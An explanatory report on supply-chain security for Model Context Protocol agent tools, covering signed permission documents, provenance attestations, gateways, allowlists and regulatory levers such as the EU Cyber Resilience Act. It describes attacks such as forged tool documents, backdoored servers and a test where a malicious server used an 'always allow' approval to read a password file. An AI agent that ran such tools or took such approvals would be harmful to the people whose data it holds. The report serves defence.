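All 48 of Metere's automated tests passed. In them, the host refused all 31 attempts to disguise a forbidden tool name and all 12 invalid documents. Earlier testing had shown that a document signed for one web address also worked at another, and Metere added the eighth check to fix this weakness. Listing addresses is still optional, so an attacker could copy a document that lists none to another server, though they would also have to get that server onto the host's own list of permitted servers.

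In a larger test, a language model wrote 27,025 different tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the host refused all of them. These numbers add little evidence, as Metere partly acknowledges. The host accepts only exact matches to the tool names on its list, and the model had no signing key, so cleverer attempts would not have helped. The tests did not cover a stolen signing key or a server that misuses the tools it is allowed to offer.

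#### What the document does not establish

This is a check on permission, not provenance, because the document contains a version number but no source repository, commit or digest of the program. An operator could replace the program and keep serving the same document. The document also has no expiry date, and Metere leaves the revocation of compromised keys to future work.

It also does little for local servers. The proposal lets a server send the document in its first exchange with the host, but by then a local server's code is already running.

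Public servers do not yet publish these documents. To use Google's server, Enclawed instead relies on an extension that contains the server's address and the permitted tools and is signed by a key Enclawed trusts. The host then skips the document check. In practice this is a list of approved tools (an allowlist), which a company could use without waiting for Google to act.

Metere wants MCP's maintainers to adopt the format so that any host could check any server. The June 2026 paper lists submitting it to the maintainers as a next step, although its acknowledgements mention a companion proposal, number 2809, in the MCP project's repository.

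### Signed records for each tool

Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, propose a signed record for each tool t:

TAR(t) = Sign( H(def(t)) ‖ version(t) ‖ timestamp ‖ deps(t) )

H(def(t)) is a digest of the tool's definition, deps(t) is a digest of its dependencies, and ‖ denotes concatenation. The server signs the result with its own key, and a public log keeps a copy. Before every call, the host would check the signature, compare the definition with the one the user approved, make sure the version had not gone backwards, and compare the dependencies with a list of known-good ones.

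This would catch rewritten tool descriptions and different dependencies, two of the changes that package provenance misses. But the record contains no digest of the server's own code, so an author could add a backdoor, leave the definition and dependencies alone, and pass all four checks. Acharya and Gupta recognise that a tool's behaviour can change while its description stays the same. For a remote server, the host would also have to trust the operator to report which dependencies the server is running.

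The designers estimate that the checks would take less than 2 milliseconds per call, but they haven't built the system. They also estimate that their wider design covers 91% of known attack types, but they got that figure by matching planned defences to a list of attacks, so it doesn't show how many attacks the design would stop in practice.

The signed releases that Aun and colleagues used in their leak experiments cover the code as well. The publisher signs a digest of the whole package, including dependencies, and separate signed metadata identifies the current release. A host could combine these signatures with Acharya and Gupta's digest of the tool definition and add provenance to show where the package came from.

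All these host checks can miss a server, because a launch command can start any program, including a script that downloads the real server later. A host that checks provenance for `npx` commands would therefore have to refuse commands it doesn't recognise. Even then, a user could start the server separately and give the host its local web address, so the host would never receive the launch command.

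### Microsoft's requirements for Windows

An operating system sees every program that starts, whichever host starts it. Microsoft is using this position to build a registry of MCP servers into Windows. Stanley, in *MCP security isn't inevitable*, lists its baseline requirements:

- The publisher signs the code, so that users can tell where it came from and Microsoft can revoke it.
- The package has an identity that Windows can recognise.
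- The server declares the privileges it needs.
- The server does not silently change its tool definitions.
- The server passes security testing before it enters the registry.

These requirements cover some things that provenance leaves out, especially changes to tool definitions. But a code signature identifies the publisher, not the source commit or the build. If an attacker altered the build before the publisher signed it, the signature would still be valid. SLSA provenance might reveal that the build came from the wrong repository or workflow, although it would have missed the TanStack attack.

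Stanley calls the requirements Microsoft's "direction", so some may not be in force. The requirements would also have little effect if a host could ignore the Windows registry and start servers itself.

Windows could close that gap by refusing all unsigned programs, but many MCP servers are scripts. When a user runs a JavaScript server, Windows starts Node.js, which reads the server's code from a text file. Windows can check that file only if Node.js supports the check. A company could block Node.js, but the company's developers would probably object.

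### Company gateways

A company gateway relays traffic between employees' agents and remote tools. It can refuse servers the company hasn't approved, hide individual tools, and compare tool descriptions with the approved versions. Employees can't turn it off from their own computers. But stdio traffic between a host and a local server doesn't pass through the gateway, so the gateway can't stop a local tool from reading files.

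InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues that companies therefore need to enforce rules beyond the gateway, at the earliest control points they can trust. For local tools, a company could send all package downloads through its own package store that checks provenance. It would also need to block employees from reaching npm directly.

A list of approved web addresses can become unsafe when a domain on it expires. Ox Security examined 5,095 hostnames from public MCP registries and found that more than 2% no longer led anywhere. According to *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026), some of those domains were for sale. If a company's list included one of them, whoever bought the domain could pass the gateway's check.

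### Where refusal already works

Linux distributions routinely refuse packages that fail a signature check, and most users never notice. Nesbitt explains that Debian and Fedora build packages on their own machines, from source that a vetted group of packagers uploads, and sign the results with an archive key. The installer already has the key, so it doesn't need a record of the right repository for each package. Every package in the official archive should pass the check, so a failure is a good reason to stop the installation.

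Homebrew also builds its packages centrally. Sigstore's example checks that a package came from the workflow `dispatch-rebottle.yml` in Homebrew's main repository. The same check can cover other packages from that workflow, whereas on npm the expected repository differs from project to project. Homebrew's provenance was still in public beta when Sigstore wrote the example. Homebrew's installer has long compared downloads with digests in its package definitions, and Homebrew controls those definitions too.

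Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, works differently because its containers come from many builders. A component called an admission controller can refuse a user's request to start a container. It checks signatures only if an administrator sets a rule requiring it, but that rule then applies to everyone who uses that group of machines, and ordinary users can't override it.

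Even when an administrator runs the check, someone has to specify what provenance to expect. The Kubernetes project has signed its own container images since version 1.24, but the signature shows only that an image went through the official release process. According to Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026), users who wanted to check provenance had to know the builder, signer and repository for each project, and few did. To address this, the project announced verification summaries in October 2026, so that users need to trust only one signer.

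Agent tools have few of these advantages. Their developers build them separately, on many systems. *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a study of 33,563 server builds conducted by Island, a security company. Among packages with a known number of maintainers, 84% listed only one. Island's *your ai can be given secret instructions in plain english* cautions that a listed maintainer may be a company or an automated account. Either way, a verifier would have to deal with thousands of separate publishers.

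Building every MCP server centrally would be hard. Schipper counted an average of 418 new repositories with an MCP server each day in the month to early September 2026. Reviewing each one for an hour would take 52 people working eight hours every day, not counting updates. A distribution of agent tools would have to leave most of them out, as Debian does with most software.

An organisation could realistically maintain a smaller distribution by choosing a few hundred popular servers, checking or rebuilding each release, and signing a summary that any host could verify. Companies are in an even better position because they already have an administrator who can decide which tools employees need.

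### The start-up problem

If a host began refusing unattested tools today, it would refuse most of them. At the registry-wide adoption rates of 2.0% to 6.6% given earlier, it would refuse 93.4% to 98.0% of packages. Those rates include many old packages that nobody would want to run, so the table also gives more favourable ones. The last column multiplies the refusal rate by 30 tools:

| Population | Share with attestations | Tools refused, of 30 |
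|---|---|---|
| Whole registries, lowest rate | 2.0% | 29 |
| Whole registries, highest rate | 6.6% | 28 |
| MCP servers on npm and PyPI | 41% | 18 |
| Popular, active npm packages | 51.4% | 15 |

Even at the best of these rates, the user would lose half their tools.

If a check requires provenance for every tool, and each tool independently has a chance p of having it, a host with n tools can run all of them with probability pⁿ. For this to reach 50%, p must be at least 0.5^(1/n), which is 87% for a host with 5 tools and 97.7% for one with 30. Tools from the same publisher tend to have provenance together, so the true thresholds would be somewhat lower, but a universal rule would still need nearly complete coverage.

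A host needs provenance only for the servers its users want, not for all 74,101 in Schipper's index.

### Warnings

A host could start by warning about unattested tools. Nothing stops working, and the host's developers learn which tools a strict rule would block. For these reasons, Stacklok recommends ToolHive's warning mode for migration.

Warnings are weak protection. With attestations on 41% of tools, a user with 30 tools would see about 18 warnings, nearly all about honest tools. Chi argues in *Every 10th MCP server is one person* that people have told developers for a decade to be careful what they install from npm, and the attacks have continued. Chi's company, Archestra, sells an alternative, but the record of ignored attestations supports the argument.

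A user asked for approval can also allow more than they intended. Ox Security tested this with Claude Code and an older model, Haiku 3.5. A malicious server requested access to a harmless file, and the user chose to always allow the request. The server then requested a file of a type that often holds passwords, and got it without another prompt. According to Muncaster, Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour of "always allow".

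Stanley compares MCP with UPnP, a set of protocols that lets home devices find and configure each other without asking the user. Security-conscious operators disabled or isolated UPnP, while most people kept the convenient default. If a check on agent tools stays in warning mode and never becomes strict, most people could likewise keep running tools that fail it.

### Exemptions

Exemptions let a host refuse by default and still run particular tools. As with pnpm, exempting a single release is safer than exempting a whole package.

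An exemption for an agent tool should name an exact digest and have an end date. Otherwise, if a company exempts a tool because it has no provenance, a malicious update to that tool could pass the check under the same exemption. pnpm has an optional setting to remove exemptions a project no longer needs.

Package authors could also declare exceptions. Santos-Grueiro tested a policy in which packages state publicly which release lines they publish by hand, so that installers don't expect provenance for those lines. The policy would have admitted two or three of the 17 malicious releases that pnpm's full rule flags, which is a modest loss. But an attacker who can change the declaration could exempt their own release, so changes should take effect only after a delay.

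### Deadlines for new releases

A deadline could apply only to new releases. For example, a host could announce that it will refuse any package uploaded without provenance after 1 July 2027. Tools that people already use would keep working, and authors would have time to change how they publish.

This gives up less protection than it seems to, because an attacker who steals an author's credentials has to upload something new, and the registry records the upload date. Such a rule would still have refused all 41 malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction. The host would need to check each file's upload date, because PyPI lets authors add files to a recent release.

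If a package's author does nothing, its users would stay on the last release before the deadline and miss later security fixes, unless someone exempted those fixes. The deadline also would not help with malicious authors, malicious packages already on the registry, or remote servers.

### Company allowlists

A company can avoid most of the start-up problem by approving a short list of tools. Chi expects most companies to vet only the twenty servers they use and to keep fixed versions of them in a single catalogue.

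If those twenty resembled the MCP servers on npm and PyPI, about 8 would have attestations. For these, the company could record the expected repository and workflow and have a verifier check each update. For the other 12, it could review the source, build the package itself and sign the result, so every tool on the list would have evidence. Some builds would need manual work, since Solarin and colleagues' software completed only about half of its npm builds automatically, but a security team could manage that for 12 packages, though not for 70,000.

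The company would then have a single administrator and few signers, and would build some of the tools centrally, much like a small Linux distribution. It could enforce the list through managed hosts and its package store, and through the gateway for remote tools. Employees would have to wait for approval of new tools, and if that took weeks, some would run them on personal computers instead. An agent that finds and installs its own tools during a task could install only those on the list.

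## Who could make the check compulsory

A company can impose an allowlist on its employees, but someone using an agent at home has no administrator to impose one. They would get a mandatory check only if the maker of their host built one in and left it on. Host makers could do this on their own or under pressure from the maintainers of MCP, large customers, or governments.

### The protocol's maintainers

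According to the Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, the Core Maintainers decide which proposals enter the specification. They could write that a host "MUST" refuse any local server whose provenance fails verification, which would make refusal a condition of conforming. But anyone can ship a host that ignores this requirement, and the violation may go unnoticed unless somebody tests the host.

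MCP has adopted SEP-2484, a March 2026 proposal under which a change to the protocol's observable behaviour cannot become final until someone has written a conformance test for it. A separate file must list every "must" and "should" in the proposal, with either a test or a reason for having none. Failing a "should" produces only a warning. The July 2026 specification was the first release under SEP-2484, according to Carleton (2026), a Core Maintainer who works at Anthropic.

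#### Whether a test could observe a refusal

SEP-2484 counts behaviour as observable if the program at the other end of the connection could detect it. This includes messages, HTTP status codes, and a local program's output and exit code. SEP-2484 exempts advice on hardening an implementation, and lets proposals omit tests for what a client displays or how it works internally. The consent dialog in SEP-1024 is something a client displays, so it probably would not have needed a test. SEP-2484 also doesn't apply to proposals that were already final.

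A provenance check could fall under the same exemption, because a server that fails the check never starts and so receives no messages. The proposal's sponsor, who guides it through review, decides what counts as a requirement and could treat verification as an internal matter.

The result of the check is easier to observe. A test could use a harmless server that reports when it starts:

1. The test gives the host a launch command for a package with valid provenance from the expected repository. The server must start, which shows that the host is working and doesn't refuse everything.
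2. The test offers copies of the package with one fault each: an altered file, an invalid signature, the wrong repository, a missing attestation, or an attestation that the host can't download.
3. The host passes if none of the faulty copies starts.

MCP's tests already simulate attacks to improve security, according to Carleton's *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses*. Before a test could include a wrong repository, the specification would have to define where a host finds the expected one. The requirement should also say that a host "must not start" a package that fails the check, rather than that it "must verify" the package, because only the host can see whether verification happened.

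Even a good test would have little force, because the scores determine tiers for software development kits (SDKs) but not for hosts. SDKs are the libraries that developers use to build Model Context Protocol (MCP) programs. MCP's *SDKs Tiering System* requires a score of 100% for the top tier, 80% for the second and no minimum for the third. The instructions in Socket's *@modelcontextprotocol/conformance* are for running the tests on a small example client, so a perfect score doesn't show what a product built with the same SDK does before it launches a server.

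In September 2026, Carleton was due to introduce a hosted service for testing finished clients and servers. Outsiders could use something similar to expose hosts that start faulty packages. Any implementation of the Model Context Protocol can run the tests, but none has to.

The maintainers also have reasons to hesitate. They want people to adopt MCP, and a strict rule would currently block most servers.

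#### The Agentic AI Foundation

In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. No single company owns the foundation. Its board decides on budgets and membership, while MCP's maintainers still control the technical direction. The foundation therefore cannot order hosts to check provenance, but it could pay for what a check needs, such as a maintained list of expected repositories or a service that rebuilds popular servers.

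### Companies that make hosts

A host maker has the most direct power, because one update can change the default for all its users. Google has used similar power with its Chrome browser, which since 2018 has rejected newly issued website certificates unless they appear in public logs. Certificate issuers complied because few customers would pay for a certificate that fails in Chrome. Agent tool authors are harder to pressure, because most are small teams and volunteers with no paying customers to lose.

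A host maker that made the check compulsory on its own would lose users to its rivals, but several could avoid this by announcing a common deadline for new releases. Without such an agreement, a host maker's main incentive is to avoid blame for an attack. This has produced uneven results, as the vendors' responses to AIR's report on pinned plugins showed.

A company can easily test whether its own host refuses a bad package. Outsiders could run the same test on the finished product, but they would also need to see the host's exemptions, because a host could pass every test and still exempt the hundred most popular servers from the check.

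### Large buyers

A bank or a hospital group can refuse to buy a host that lacks the check. It also has a better reason than a host maker to insist on the check, because it suffers the harm when a malicious tool steals its data.

MCP has already changed to meet the needs of large organisations. Its Enterprise Managed Authorization extension lets an employer's login system control access to MCP servers, and the OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop* (2026) describes a planned test of how different companies' products handle it. The extension establishes who may connect to a server but not which code the server runs. Buyers could ask for provenance checks in the same way, and a host maker that built the feature for them could offer it to everyone.

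A buyer can detect non-compliance by testing the agent with faulty packages before signing the contract and again after each update. It can also inspect the computers the agent runs on, though this is harder when they belong to the supplier.

*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026), a post on the Agentic AI Foundation's website, describes one way to check a supplier. An open-source gateway called cMCP runs inside a processor's protected memory, applies a written policy to each tool call and signs a record of the decisions. The processor signs a statement that includes a digest of the policy, so a buyer can confirm that the supplier used the agreed rules.

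The contract would have to add provenance to those rules. cMCP is still a preview, and it attests to what the gateway did but not what the tool's server did. The project has not yet added build provenance for cMCP itself. Such processors can also be physically attacked with equipment that costs less than $1,000.

### The US government's signed form

The US government tried to use its buying power to improve software security. In May 2021, after the SolarWinds attack, President Biden issued Executive Order 14028, which called for secure development practices in software sold to federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies operate, then required agencies to obtain a signed statement from each software producer that it followed certain of these practices. OMB set this requirement in memorandum M-22-18, issued in September 2022.

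OMB and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released a standard secure software attestation form in March 2024. If a producer couldn't sign it, the agency using the product had to ask OMB for an extension to keep using it, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). On paper, agencies had to refuse software without a signed form by default, but they could seek exemptions.

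The form would have done little for agent tools because it did not apply to open-source software that agencies obtained directly for free. A federal employee who installed a volunteer's MCP server, for example, would not have needed the form.

#### A promise and a proof

The form and a provenance record are both called attestations, but the form was a senior employee's promise that the company followed certain practices. One of these was to maintain provenance for its code and for third-party components, as far as feasible. The agency did not receive the provenance records. A false statement could lead to prosecution, but nobody could detect one by reading the form.

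A program can check SLSA provenance automatically and refuse a file that fails. But provenance can't show whether a company trains its developers, protects their accounts or fixes reported flaws. The form covered some of these practices, and a false promise on it could at least have legal consequences.

In January 2025, Biden ordered officials to prepare procurement rules that would require machine-readable forms and supporting documents. CISA would have checked a sample of the forms against the documents. The Trump administration later withdrew the plan for the rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

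OMB dropped the whole requirement on 23 January 2026. The memorandum, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), argues that the policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and neglected insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form, but they must keep an inventory of their software and set security requirements that match their own risks.

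Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, disputes that the form was a heavy burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner argues that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already. SAFECode mainly complained that the form covered only some of the practices that the government's standards body recommends. Lipner's argument is convincing for large suppliers, but it doesn't apply to a volunteer with no security programme.

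An agency could still require provenance checks in its own contracts. Vought's memorandum also lets agencies ask suppliers for a list of software components, which for a cloud platform should cover what is running. Such a list would be useful for remote tools, although the agency would have to trust the operator's list.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) regulates software and hardware products that companies supply commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network, whoever buys them. Manufacturers must assess the risks, ship products without known exploitable flaws, use secure default settings, and provide security updates for at least five years in most cases. They must also keep a list of each product's components, including at least its direct dependencies.

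The duties take effect in stages:

- **Since 11 September 2026**, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. The first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72.
- **From 11 December 2027**, the main requirements apply. Products already on the market are exempt until their manufacturer substantially modifies them, but the reporting duty covers them too.

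An incident counts as severe if it could put malicious code on a user's systems, so the maker of a commercial MCP server would have to report a hijacked release.

National authorities can demand technical documents, carry out coordinated inspections and buy products under a false identity to test them. They can also order a product off the market. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

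#### Which agent tools the Act covers

Coverage depends on how a tool reaches the user and whether someone makes money from it. In July 2026, the European Commission published guidance on both questions, which is not legally binding. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the Act covers software the user downloads or installs, but usually not software that runs only on someone else's machine. Applying the guidance to agent tools gives roughly these results:

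| Product | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer's free, open-source local server | No | Nobody makes money from it |
| A local server that a company sells | Yes | The user installs a commercial product |
| A free local server that brings in customers for a company's paid service | Probably | The company makes money through another service |
| An independent operator's remote server | Usually not | The user receives no software |
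| A remote server that a host's maker runs and the host needs in order to work | Yes, as part of the host | The Act covers remote processing that a product depends on |
| A host that a company supplies commercially for users to install | Yes | The user installs a commercial product |

Registries are mostly outside the Act too, because hosting packages doesn't count as supplying them commercially.

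An organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use may count as a "steward". The Agentic AI Foundation could be one for MCP's libraries. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain problems, but the European Commission confirms that they face no fines. It is less clear whether organisations that help only incidentally are stewards, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*.

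#### Whether the Act requires provenance checks

The Act requires manufacturers to use due diligence when they build other people's components, including free ones, into their products. Its examples are looking for the EU's CE conformity mark, reviewing the component's update history, searching for known flaws, and running extra tests. It doesn't mention build provenance. A manufacturer could also check provenance, but could probably comply without doing so.

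The due diligence rule covers the tools that a host maker ships with its product, but probably not a server that the user adds later. Two other rules provide a stronger argument for a check. Manufacturers must assess the risks of any use they can reasonably foresee, and host makers certainly foresee that users will add tools. Where relevant to those risks, products must also protect programs against changes that the user has not authorised. An authority could therefore ask a host maker why its product runs an altered package without a check. The host maker could reply that sandboxing or a fixed digest deals with the same risk.

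Technical standards could settle the question, because a product that meets an official European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A standard for hosts could include provenance checks. The EU had published no such standards as of 13 September 2026, according to *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026).

On matters the Act already covers, national governments can't set stricter rules for software on sale. They can still set stricter rules for what they buy, and for the software that essential services such as energy companies use. A country could therefore require provenance checks in its hospitals before the EU required them everywhere.

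Liability may give host makers another reason to require the check. A separate EU directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, including software, even if they weren't at fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court would still have to decide that a host without a provenance check was defective, which is far from certain while no major host has one.

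### Why users won't fix this alone

A user who turned on a strict check today would lose many of their tools, and no author would change how they publish for one user. If the main hosts all introduced the check on the same date, authors would have a strong reason to provide provenance attestations, and each user would lose fewer tools.

Users who skip the check also put others at risk, because malware like that in the TanStack attack spreads through its victims' own packages. A user who skips it to save time suffers only a small part of the resulting harm.

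These are good reasons for a common rule, but they don't settle who should bear the burden.

#### The burden on volunteers

Moving releases to a supported build service takes work, and some authors would give up rather than do it. The usual response is to place the duty on companies, as the Cyber Resilience Act does. OpenSSF's *CRA Readiness Guide for Maintainers and Developers* stresses that manufacturers can't pass their due diligence on to open-source maintainers.

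In practice, though, some of the work would still fall to volunteers. If a host refuses a tool, its users will ask the author to fix the problem, regardless of who is legally responsible.

There is a similar debate about the Act's voluntary security attestations, which the EU has not set up yet and which would let manufacturers reuse an assessment of an open-source component. Madalin Neag, writing for OpenSSF in *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance*, warns that relying on projects to assess themselves could upset the balance the Act struck for open source. *ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026) supports attestations, arguing that they could cut manufacturers' costs and bring projects long-term funding.

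It is uncertain whether that money would reach volunteers. In a discussion hosted by the Eclipse Foundation, one participant asked whether a project that charged for its attestation would legally become a manufacturer. Another replied that the fee would pay for help with compliance, not for the software.

The Act allows others, including manufacturers, users and public bodies, to start and pay for these assessments. The same approach could work for provenance. Only the author can produce a record of their own build, but a host maker could rebuild a popular tool and sign the result without any work from the author.

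#### Dependence on a few build platforms

Most package provenance today comes from GitHub Actions. If every host required provenance, an author who lost access to GitHub might be unable to publish a usable tool, and a security flaw at GitHub would affect nearly everyone at once. Microsoft owns GitHub, npm, Visual Studio Code and Windows, so one company controls a major build platform, a registry, a host and an operating system.

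A rule could reduce this dependence by setting security requirements for build platforms instead of naming approved companies. Hosts could also accept packages that an independent party had rebuilt. Accepting more platforms would give authors more choice, but it would also give attackers more targets. Somebody would have to assess each new platform, because a badly run one could sign false records for any package it built.

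Siddique raises a similar concern about the organisations that vouch for evidence. An open format lets users switch between them, but Siddique acknowledges that a commercial one would bring back some of the concentration open formats are meant to avoid. Siddique also acknowledges that the largest company using a format tends to shape it around its own needs.

#### Compliance without security

Vought's criticism of the US form could apply to provenance too. Compulsory signing on Maven Central produced many signatures that failed verification, and the TanStack attack produced malware with valid records. A company under pressure to comply might also spend money on provenance when sandboxing would have done more good.

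Part of this criticism applies only to paperwork. Agencies could collect thousands of forms without learning whether any were true, but a host that refuses packages that fail the check immediately stops some attacks, including uploads from an attacker's laptop.

A rule that required only "an attestation" would not keep impostors out, because they can supply one too. A regulator or buyer should instead test whether a host starts packages with known faults, and should change the faults from time to time so that developers can't prepare for a fixed list.
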